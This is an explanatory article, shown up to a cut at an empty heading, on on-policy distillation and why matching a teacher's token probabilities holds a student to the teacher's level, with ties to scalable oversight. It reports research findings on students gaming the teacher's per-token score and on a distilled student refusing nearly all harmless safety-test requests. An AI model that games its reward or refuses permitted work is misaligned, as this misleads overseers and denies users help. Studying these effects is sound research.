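# Why dense teacher supervision cannot by itself supervise students beyond the teacher

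## How a teacher model grades every token a student writes

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, under the supervision of another, the teacher. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer and gives, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rates more likely than the student does, and lowers it for tokens that the teacher rates less likely. *MiniLLM* (2023) and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) brought the idea into language-model research. By 2026, developers were using it as a late stage in training some of the largest models with published recipes.

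A language model processes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than a hundred thousand entries. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far, and these probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer ends. Researchers call a model that assigns probabilities this way a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning.

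The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and for an answer of a thousand tokens that product is too small to handle comfortably. Practitioners therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, one with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.6. Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of +0.69 means the first probability is twice the second, whether the token is common or rare.

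### Who writes the text, and how often feedback comes

Developers have long had two main ways to train a model with broad knowledge to solve problems or follow instructions. On-policy distillation combines one property from each.

In imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the student is trained to predict each token of answers written by a teacher (or a person). The feedback is dense because the student learns from every token. But the student sees only the situations that a competent writer gets into. When it writes on its own, it will make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then have to continue a text unlike anything in its training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the analysis of this problem to DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011. If an imitator errs at a small rate ε in the situations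 the expert encounters, its total error over T steps can grow, in the worst case, in proportion to εT², because one mistake may lead to errors at every remaining step. DAgger's remedy was to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, which works only where the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes removes the mismatch by training the student on its own attempts. A grader, often a program that compares the final answer with a known result, gives each finished attempt a single score, called the outcome reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This feedback is sparse. Kevin Lu's October 2025 post for Thinking Machines, *On-Policy Distillation*, gives the example of a student that wrongly answers 21 to a mathematics problem. The score does not show whether the mistake was in the order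 of operations or the arithmetic. According to Lu, reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits of information per attempt, regardless of its length, while in distillation the number grows with the number of tokens. Process reward models also provide denser feedback, by grading the separate steps of a solution.

On-policy distillation keeps the student as the writer and takes the feedback on every token from the teacher.

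| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A teacher or a person | On every token |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | The student | Once per finished answer |
| On-policy distillation | The student | On every token |

### The objective and the training loop

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything the student wrote before it. The quantity that training reduces is the reverse KL (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which at one position is

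$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

In words, it is the average, over the student's own choices, of the log of the student's probability minus the log of the teacher's. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Turning the sign around gives the reward for a single token. If the student gives the token it drew a probability of $p_t$ and the teacher gives it $q_t$, the reward is

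$$r_t = \log q_t - \log p_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, one right and one wrong. The student gives the right token a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the student draws the right token, its reward is ln(0.6/0.3) = +0.69. If it draws the wrong one, its reward is ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. Its average reward is therefore 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.7 × 0.56, or about −0.18, and the reverse KL at this position is about 0.18. Each update moves probability toward the right token. Both rewards shrink as the student's probability for that token approaches 0.6, where they reach zero. This is the root of the teacher ceiling, the claim that a student trained only to match a teacher ends no better than that teacher. The student is pulled toward 0.6 because the teacher prefers that token, not because the token is right.

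KL is called "reverse" when it averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher might write. The difference matters when a small student cannot reproduce a large teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate it with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL spreads the student across both peaks and the low-probability region between them, while reverse KL concentrates it on one peak. *MiniLLM* preferred reverse KL because a student spread over everything its teacher might write also puts probability on text the teacher would never produce.

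One round of training, as Thinking Machines implemented it, goes like this:

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the software records the log-probability the student gave to every token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the same text and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens. It generates nothing, so a single pass through the teacher is enough.
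3. The software subtracts the student's figure from the teacher's at each position. The result is the reward for that token.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning update raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.
5. The updated student writes new answers and the round begins again. The teacher stays fixed throughout.

Anyone who already runs reinforcement learning has most of this machinery, and Lu says the change may take only a single line of code. In this version, a token's grade doesn't depend on what the token leads to later. In one of Lu's examples, a small student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, a much larger model that solves the problem, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize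 the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from what the student had already written.

Implementations differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. The version that needs the least computation scores only the token the student drew. At the two-token position above, it gives a reward of +0.69 on some passes and −0.56 on others, which averages out only over many samples. A negative reward also doesn't show which token would have been better, so, as Song and Zheng point out, a token that the teacher rates as likely but the student almost never draws receives little direct correction. Other implementations compare the two models over the entire vocabulary at each position. DeepSeek's engineers chose this for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) because they found the sampled version noisy and often unstable, and they had to build special storage for the teachers' internal states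 to make it practical. A compromise is to compare only the handful of tokens the teacher ranks highest.

### What made it attractive

The method spread mainly because it takes little compute. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teacher-written answers and compared two ways of training it further, using only mathematics and coding problems. Before this further training, the model scored 55.0 on AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it to 74.4 and took 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation also scored higher than reinforcement learning on every other benchmark in the comparison.

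Those hours start at the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and exclude the teacher's training. The larger Qwen3 models had gone through a four-stage process that included two stages of reinforcement learning, so the developer had already used compute to discover what the student then learned with less.

Yang and colleagues also argued that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve. They gave each model 64 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning left the share solved at 90.0 percent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent, a difference of one problem out of thirty. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) extended the same test to 1,024 attempts with a smaller pair, a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion. With one attempt,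 the distilled student solved 12.0 percent of AIME 2024, against 4.2 percent for the same model before distillation. With 64 attempts, the undistilled model was slightly ahead. With 1,024, it led by 70.0 percent to 53.3, and it also led on two of the other three competitions and tied on the third. At least in small students, distillation seems to increase how often the student answers correctly more than it widens the range of problems the student can solve.

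Thinking Machines set out to replicate the Qwen3 result with a student that scored 60 percent on AIME 2024 after imitation training on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent in about 150 steps and 77,000 prompts. Lu estimates that further imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. Thinking Machines ran the distillation itself, but the baselines it beat are less certain, because the imitation figure is extrapolated to two million prompts and the reinforcement-learning figure is the Qwen team's own.

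In a cleaner second experiment from the same post, Lu trained a base model by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in under ten steps, while reinforcement learning had taken seventy, and Lu estimates that training the copy used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Lu's explanation is that most of the work in reinforcement learning is search, trying variations until one works. The student learns faster because it can copy a good strategy the teacher has already found, without repeating the search.

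Gains from on-policy distillation are not guaranteed. In one run in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a very small student trained on logic puzzles with plain on-policy distillation improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training and never got back to the teacher's level.

### Merging specialists in 2026

Developers use the method on small models because it takes little compute. They use it on large models more because it helps combine skills from different domains. A developer wants one model that is good at mathematics, software engineering, web search and conversation, but reinforcement learning on all of these at once tends to make the model worse in one domain as it improves in another. Many developers therefore train a separate specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning, then distil all the specialists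 into one student. Each prompt goes to the specialist for its domain, which acts as the teacher.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared distillation from specialists with the alternatives on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They scaled results so that 0 is the student's level before merging and 1 is the specialists' level. Distillation scored 0.94, joint reinforcement learning on all domains 0.88, the better of two ways of averaging the specialists' weights 0.86, and imitation of the specialists' answers 0.82. In instruction following and software engineering, the distilled student reached its plateau within about 30,000 samples per domain, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more. The ranking may partly reflect how carefully each alternative was tuned. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a later study in which well-tuned imitation matched multi-teacher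 distillation and weight merging recovered most of the gains.

Xiaomi used the recipe for a model with 309 billion parameters, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the merged student with its best teacher on twelve benchmarks. Their scores are within two points of each other on nine of them. The widest gap is on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the student scored 45.4 and the teacher 51.7. The student scored slightly higher on several benchmarks, but these gains can't be attributed to distillation alone because Xiaomi's engineers by default add an outcome reward to the teacher's score. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the added reward in the successor, MiMo-V2.5, is meant to keep the student from being limited by the ability of any single teacher.

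For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the joint reinforcement-learning stage of its previous model with distillation from more than ten specialist models. It still used reinforcement learning earlier in the pipeline, when training the specialists.

*GLM-5* (2026) differs from these, though surveys tend to group them together, because its teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages of its own training rather than separately trained specialists. Distillation comes last, to recover skills that later stages had eroded. Thinking Machines had shown this effect on a small scale. After a Qwen3 model was trained on a company's internal documents, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83 percent without losing the new knowledge.

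Other developers have removed outcome rewards from the merging stage entirely. *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven specialists with the automatic graders switched off. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a merger of twelve, says that a reward term would have left room to surpass the teachers, and that the developers "deliberately traded away" that room because they only wanted to match the specialists. The technique can also transfer behaviour as well as skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of two experts, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour, so the final model learns much of its conduct from a teacher's token probabilities.

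### When the supervisor is not the stronger party

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Ordinary training assumes a judge that can tell good work from bad, such as a person comparing two answers or a program that has the correct answer. This assumption fails for a proof that no available reader can follow, or for a change to a large program with a flaw that would take a reviewer weeks to find. Researchers have proposed giving the judge an AI assistant, breaking the work into pieces small enough to check, or having two models argue opposite sides in front of the judge. A dense signal is appealing here because a model that people have reason to trust could score every token in millions of tokens of another system's work, which no human reviewer could do.

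Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker model's supervision, ends up better than its supervisor. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, with a small model in the human role. It can happen because the stronger model may already have the relevant ability from earlier training, and the weaker model's labels, even with errors, may be enough to indicate which ability to use. Whether the stronger model then uses that ability or copies the errors depends on the form of the supervision and on how closely training makes the model fit it.

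In the efficiency results above, the teacher could already do what the student was learning to do. In oversight of more capable systems, the student is more capable than the teacher. If the student gave the right token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the student would lose reward for its higher confidence in the right token. The question is whether a teacher's score on every token can, by itself, take a student beyond the teacher, and if not, what has to be added.

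## Why matching the teacher's probabilities pulls the student to the teacher's level

A teacher's token scores alone cannot take a student past the teacher and keep it there. If a student is able to copy its teacher and trains for long enough only on the teacher's probabilities, it ends up writing every possible answer exactly as often as the teacher would, so it also succeeds exactly as often. This argument assumes nothing about language or reasoning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support it, and in the runs where students did not end up matching the teacher, one of the argument's conditions failed.

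### The argument in four premises

1. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every prefix the student reaches. (A prefix is the prompt plus whatever the student has written so far.)
2. Nothing in the loss refers to truth or success.
3. If the student has found a better choice that the teacher rates as unlikely, the loss penalises that choice.
4. Letting the student write the text changes where the teacher corrects it, but not what the teacher corrects it toward.

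The location of the minimum follows from a standard inequality. At one prefix, write $p(v)$ for the student's probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ for the teacher's. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the student's average reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right] \;\le\; \log \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \;=\; \log 1 \;=\; 0.$$

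The two sides are equal only when $q(v)/p(v)$ is the same for every token. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, that means $p = q$. The highest possible average reward is therefore zero, and a student reaches it only by matching the teacher.

The same holds for complete answers. If the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the first token, it reaches each possible second position as often as the teacher does. If it also matches there, it reaches each possible third position as often, and so on to the end of the answer. The two models therefore give every complete answer the same probability, so their average scores are equal under any grader. Developers sometimes replace reverse KL with another measure of distance between distributions, but the minimum is still where the student matches the teacher. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin,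 2026) points out that the usual choices all share this goal. They differ in how fast the student reaches it and in which tokens it learns first.

The loss formula contains two log-probabilities and no correct answer, so the loss does not depend on whether the teacher is right. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested what this means in practice in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*. They built two training sets from a large set of mathematics problems, one of 7,000 problems that two teachers had both solved and another of 7,000 that both had got wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 25.5 percent on six competitions before distillation. Its teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a model of the same size that had been through reinforcement learning. The student gained 4.4 points from the problems the teacher could solve and 6.1 points from those it couldn't. With a second student and a different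 reinforcement-trained teacher, the gains were 13.4 and 13.7 points.

So the student was learning the teacher's way of working rather than its correct answers, and the teacher worked in much the same way whether or not it got the right answer. This doesn't show that a teacher's errors are harmless. A model that misses the final answer may still reason well for most of its solution, and each problem's label relied on a single attempt by each teacher. The experiment also didn't test a teacher whose tokens were bad throughout.

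*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) defines on-policy distillation by its use of the student's own prefixes. The target at each prefix is the teacher's distribution, just as it is when the student trains on text from elsewhere, so a student that is already ahead of the teacher is still pulled back toward the teacher's level.

### The conditions on the conclusion

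The teacher ceiling depends on four conditions. The student must be able to represent the teacher's distribution (realizability). The training data must cover the situations the student will later face. Training must run until the loss reaches its minimum, and it must use no other signal, such as an outcome reward. Under these conditions the student's success rate equals the teacher's, which is a stronger result than saying it can't exceed the teacher's. If any condition fails, the student can end up below or above the teacher.

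Small students usually end up below the teacher's level. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, with no task reward. When the models answered without long reasoning, the students reached 92, 74 and 55 percent of the teacher's accuracy on a single attempt. With long reasoning, where the teacher was much stronger, they reached 76, 46 and 34 percent. Scores on the validation problems levelled off early, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

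Realizability can also fail because the student lacks information the teacher has. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher after reading something the student can't see, such as a worked solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that could see the solution could rescue 77 percent of failed attempts, compared with 37 percent for the student. But the student cannot reproduce choices that depend on a text it has never read. With forward KL as the loss, the best it can do is match the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have read.

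A failure of realizability can also help the student, because a student that cannot copy a teacher's random errors may average them out. When the supervisor is the weaker model, the disagreement that remains after training (the misfit) can be a sign of improvement. Neither possibility contradicts the argument, because in both cases the student has not reached the minimum of its loss.

Pinsker's inequality limits how far the student's success rate can be from the teacher's. If $D$ is the reverse KL over a complete answer, the two rates differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A total of 0.02 keeps them within ten percentage points of each other, but over a thousand tokens that is only 0.00002 per token. At 0.001 per token, the total is 1 and the bound allows a difference of up to 71 points. Matching the teacher's probabilities still pulls the student toward the teacher, but on long answers a small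 remaining loss per token doesn't prove that the student performs at the teacher's level.

Adding an outcome reward to the distillation loss moves the minimum away from the teacher, so the ceiling no longer applies, but the loss still pulls the student toward the teacher. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that the added reward doesn't resolve the conflict with imitation, because the two terms push in opposite directions wherever the teacher gives low probability to a successful choice.

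### A student that starts ahead

In the two-token position from before, the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.6. Suppose the student's probability for that token is now higher than the teacher's, at 0.9. When the student draws the right token, its reward is ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. When it draws the wrong one, its reward is ln(0.4/0.1), or +1.39.

| | Student behind (0.3 on the right token) | Student ahead (0.9 on the right token) |
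|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right token | +0.69 | −0.41 |
| Reward for the wrong token | −0.56 | +1.39 |
| Average reward | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Probability at which both rewards reach zero | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training therefore lowers the student's probability of being right until it reaches 0.6. Suppose a problem takes ten such steps and a single wrong one ruins the answer. Before training, the student gets all ten steps right with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. Once training has converged, that probability is 0.6 to the tenth, or about 0.006. The example exaggerates the harm, because real reasoning often recovers from a mistake. It also assumes that the model draws tokens at random according to its probabilities. A model that always took its most probable token would still pick the right one at 0.6.

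The strength of the pull depends on how certain the student is. In the two-token case, the push that reverse KL exerts on the student's log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) is

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

At $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ this comes to −0.16. At $p = 0.9999$ it is only −0.0009, although the student is now further from the teacher. The factor $p(1-p)$ is nearly zero because the student rarely draws the other token, and so rarely receives the large reward for it. Under forward KL the push is $q - p$, which gives −0.3 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. Strauss and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient can approach zero under reverse KL while the two models are still far apart, whereas under forward KL it vanishes only when they match. When they used a teacher to train a student on programming interfaces published after the student's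 release, the student learned them under forward KL but not under reverse KL. The same property should protect a student that is nearly certain of something its teacher gets wrong, at least for a while, but it only delays the loss of the better choice and doesn't change where training is headed.

*Learning Beyond Full Imitation* (2026) proves a limit on copying what is useful in the teacher while keeping the student's lead, for a classifier with one correct answer. If the student already gives every wrong answer no more probability than the teacher does, any change that preserves the student's lead over each wrong answer makes it a worse imitator. The student in the example meets this condition because it gives the wrong token a probability of 0.1, while the teacher gives it 0.4. Moving the student closer to the teacher's full distribution must therefore reduce its accuracy.

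### What imitation-learning theory guarantees

The formal guarantee behind training on the student's own text comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost a policy runs up over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the learner departs from the expert, measured in the situations the learner itself gets into. Let $u$ be the most that a single departure can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

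$$J(\pi_{\text{learner}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The last term replaces the $T^2\varepsilon$ in the bound for ordinary imitation. With a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and $u = 1$, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1. The older bound allows an excess of 1,000, equivalent to a failure at every step. Running the algorithm for a finite number of rounds adds a constant to the new bound.

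The learner's guarantee is always relative to the expert's performance. Ross and colleagues write the expert as $\pi^*$, which usually denotes the best possible policy. The difference was small in their Super Mario Bros. experiment, where the expert was a near-optimal planner. But if the expert is weak, with a cost of 100, the learner's guarantee in the example above is 101, and reducing $\varepsilon$ to zero lowers it only to 100.

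The bound limits only how much worse than its expert a learner can be, so it allows the learner to do better. The proof first writes the gap between learner and expert as an exact sum over steps, in which a departure that improves on the expert counts as negative. It then replaces every departure's term with the worst case, $u$, which removes the distinction between improvements and mistakes. Training that minimises $\varepsilon$ also ignores this distinction, so the learner has to give up its good departures along with its bad ones.

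Later theory still measures the learner against the expert. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives a guarantee that a language model's shortfall in expected reward relative to its teacher shrinks with training. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that sees only a corrupted version of its expert. This learner can still learn from fixed data, but the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the task, which on-policy feedback avoids. Both results concern how well and how efficiently a learner can catch up to its teacher.

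### Whether a student can game the teacher's score

Most reward models can be gamed. They are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and a student can find poor answers that get a high predicted rating. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" by comparison, because low KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". Desirable behaviour here means only what the teacher is likely to do. If the teacher would write a wrong proof, a student with low KL writes it too and gets an excellent score, without exploiting any flaw in the reward.

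Even by the teacher's standard, the claim needs care, because each token is scored given the text before it. *Solving Without Stopping* trained students with token-level reverse KL, following the Thinking Machines recipe. Within the first ten steps of training on long reasoning, most of them stopped finishing their responses. The share of training responses in which the student closed its reasoning fell from 62 to 21 percent at 4 billion parameters and from 58 to 11 percent at 0.6 billion. Where the 4-billion-parameter student did stop, the teacher typically gave stopping a probability of 0.98. But along a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million. Each token looked like a reasonable continuation of a text that should have ended long before, so the scores did not push the student to end it. Students that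 answered directly kept stopping normally, so the problem is specific to distillation on long reasoning.

A variant of the method scores whole sequences, so each token's score includes all the disagreement that follows it. Strauss and colleagues used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on requests designed to test safety. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the harmless requests, but the trained student refused nearly all of them. Sequence-level scoring favours tokens after which the two models already agree, even when the teacher would rarely choose those tokens, and refusals probably continue in much the same words in either model. The loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher, but during training the student can also reduce it by shifting toward text on which the two models easily agree. Token-level scoring, which Thinking Machines uses, didn't produce the excess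 refusals.

### Strong students under weaker teachers

The most direct test is to distill an improved model toward its earlier self and see whether it keeps the improvement. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with JustRL-1.5B, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. According to a later paper from some of the same researchers, R1-Distill-1.5B scores 28.5 percent on AIME 2024 and JustRL-1.5B scores 51.3 percent. Li's team distilled JustRL-1.5B, the student, toward R1-Distill-1.5B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem. At each position, the loss compared the two models on the student's sixteen most probable tokens. Averaged over three competitions, the student's score fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning.

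This run comes closer than any other to meeting the conditions of the argument. Realizability holds by construction, since the student has the teacher's architecture and once had the teacher's weights. The training used no reward. The run does not show whether a larger model would lose its gains as completely, or whether the same would happen outside mathematics, the only domain tested.

When Li and colleagues swapped in a different teacher, R1-Distill-7B, the student fell to the same level as before, along an almost identical curve. R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, so if the teacher's score were simply a ceiling, the student should have improved slightly or stayed the same. The student is evidently pulled toward the teacher's behaviour, not its score. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers, which share a model family and training recipe, give nearly the same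 probabilities on the text this student writes, despite their difference in size.

Other runs support that reading. Li's team and Yang and colleagues both report that distillation from the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't improve R1-Distill-1.5B when it is the student. So this teacher leaves a 1.5-billion-parameter student at roughly the same level whether the student starts there or well above. Why that level is so far below the teacher's own is less clear. The smaller model may be unable to represent what makes the larger one better, or training may stall before it gets that far; Li's team saw unusually weak gradients in the run that began from R1-Distill-1.5B. A step toward a better model also doesn't necessarily improve the student. *When to Follow the Teacher* notes that a teacher's higher reward as a complete policy doesn't imply that every partial move in its direction helps, and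 *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* adds that the weighting in reverse KL can distort the direction of the move.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, reversed the roles of the same two models, with R1-Distill-7B as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. The student started at 56.7 percent on AIME 2024 and the teacher scored 51.3. Plain distillation lowered the student to roughly 50. Unlike the run with the earlier checkpoint, this one is close to the situation that matters for oversight, where a larger, more capable model learns from a smaller one. But it is weak evidence on its own, because it tested one student on one small benchmark and served as the baseline for the researchers' own method, Direct-OPD, which uses the teacher's change during reinforcement learning as a direction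 instead of copying its final state. The final difference of about one point between student and teacher is too small to interpret.

In the two experiments, each model of the pair gets worse when it trains toward the other. If distillation passed on ability as such, at least one of them should have improved. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this problem to motivate its own method, arguing that direct distillation from weaker models holds a strong student to a less capable policy and degrades the general ability it already has.

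A weak teacher also limits a student that starts below the teacher's level. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model under four teachers of different strength. With the weaker teachers, the student improved quickly at first but plateaued early, most clearly on hard benchmarks. The strongest teacher was the least effective, so raising the limit with a stronger teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will get near it.

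### Stopping before the match is complete

In some runs, students trained only on the teacher's probabilities do surpass the teacher. Two studies followed such students long enough to see what happened next.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models from scratch on the token probabilities of other models, with sizes from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In an appendix, they varied the amount of distillation data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and included students larger than their teachers. They measured quality by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A larger student beat its teacher only while the data were limited. With more data, its cross-entropy rose again until it equaled the teacher's. They explain that a larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes, which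 is the realizability condition, and that it reproduces that function everywhere once it has seen enough of the teacher's outputs.

This experiment tests the data condition over a wider range than any other. But its students learned from existing text rather than text they wrote themselves, so the result is relevant to on-policy distillation only if both methods have the same target. As the paper says, the result shows where the student ends up but doesn't explain why it was ahead before then.

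Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found a similar rise and fall in on-policy distillation and offered an explanation. Their models did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A small Gemma student started with a success rate of 16.5 percent, while its teacher's was 68.9 percent. The student rose to 82.8 percent during training, then fell to 73.7 percent by the end. Nine of the eleven runs they plotted, across several versions of the method, showed the same rise and fall.

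The loss used, forward KL, pulls the student to the teacher's level through its effect on each token. The gradient on a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is $p(v) - q(v)$, so training lowers the logit of any token that the student favours more than the teacher does, including tokens from attempts that succeeded. Training also improves the decisions on which the student is worse than the teacher. If these improvements come first, the student for a time has the teacher's strengths as well as its own.

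Zhong and colleagues prove that a student can temporarily surpass its teacher in a model with just two decisions, both of which must be right. Suppose the teacher makes each decision correctly with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 69 percent of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on one and 0.10 on the other, so it succeeds 9.9 percent of the time. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one worsens, the student's success rate rises to 82 percent, close to the product of 0.99 and 0.83, before falling to the teacher's 69 percent. They chose the two speeds for illustration and did not fit them to data.

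Their measurements on real runs fit this explanation. Near the peak of a run with a Qwen student, the teacher strongly disfavoured some actions from successful attempts. The student's average probability of taking these actions fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates, while its average probability of taking actions the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. By the end of the run, the student could no longer solve 25 tasks it had solved at its peak. In 92 percent of these tasks, the action that had lost the most probability was one the teacher disfavoured.

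The Gemma student was still almost five points above its teacher when training ended, so the run shows a decline toward the teacher's level but doesn't show the student reaching it. A developer could try to keep the gain by stopping training at the peak, but the distillation loss doesn't show when that is. In the two-decision model, the loss falls steadily both while the student's performance improves and while it declines. Finding the peak requires a separate measure of task success, which the teacher's probabilities don't provide.

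## What a token's probability measures and what it leaves out

The distillation loss uses only the teacher's probabilities, and a model may give a high probability to a step that it would call wrong if asked. People often describe the teacher ceiling as the point where the teacher can no longer tell good work from bad, but the loss doesn't use that judgment. A step can also be correct without bringing the answer any closer.

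### Three scores for the same step

A teacher can supply at least three different numbers for a step in a student's answer. Likelihood is the probability that the teacher would write that step. Judgment is the probability that the teacher answers "yes" when asked whether the step is correct. Progress is how much the step changes the probability of a correct final answer. Progress depends on who writes the rest of the answer, so anyone measuring it has to specify the writer.

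The remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5 is 1. The table gives invented figures for a teacher that solves this problem 60 percent of the time and completes the answer from each opening.

| Opening step | Likelihood | Judgment | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Start multiplying out 7 × 7 × 7 … | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.20 |
| Claim that every power of 7 ends in 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
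| Note that 49 is one less than a multiple of 5 | 0.01 | 0.95 | +0.35 |

The most likely opening restates the question, which makes no progress. Multiplying out is correct but prone to arithmetic slips. The last opening nearly solves the problem, because $7^{100} = 49^{50}$ and −1 to an even power is 1, but the teacher hardly ever writes it. Suppose the student writes this opening with probability 0.10 and the false claim with probability 0.02. Its distillation reward is ln(0.01/0.10) = −2.30 for the best opening and ln(0.05/0.02) = +0.92 for the false claim. Yet if asked to judge the two steps, the teacher would accept the good one and reject the false one.

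The ice-cube problem in the Thinking Machines post is a real case where likelihood and progress agree but judgment differs. The wrong final answer drew no penalty because it was predictable, although the teacher would presumably reject it if asked. The lack of a penalty is fair as a measure of progress, because the student had already gone wrong at earlier tokens and the final answer did no further damage. Likelihood and progress agree here only because the teacher can solve the problem and so gives the first wrong step a low probability.

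The same post compares the teacher to a chess program that grades each move on a scale from "blunder" to "brilliant". The program's grade measures progress, because it depends on what the move does to the position, whereas the distillation loss measures how often the teacher would play the move. The program would grade a winning move "brilliant" even if the teacher would almost never play it, but the loss would penalise that move heavily.

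### Writing an answer and accepting it

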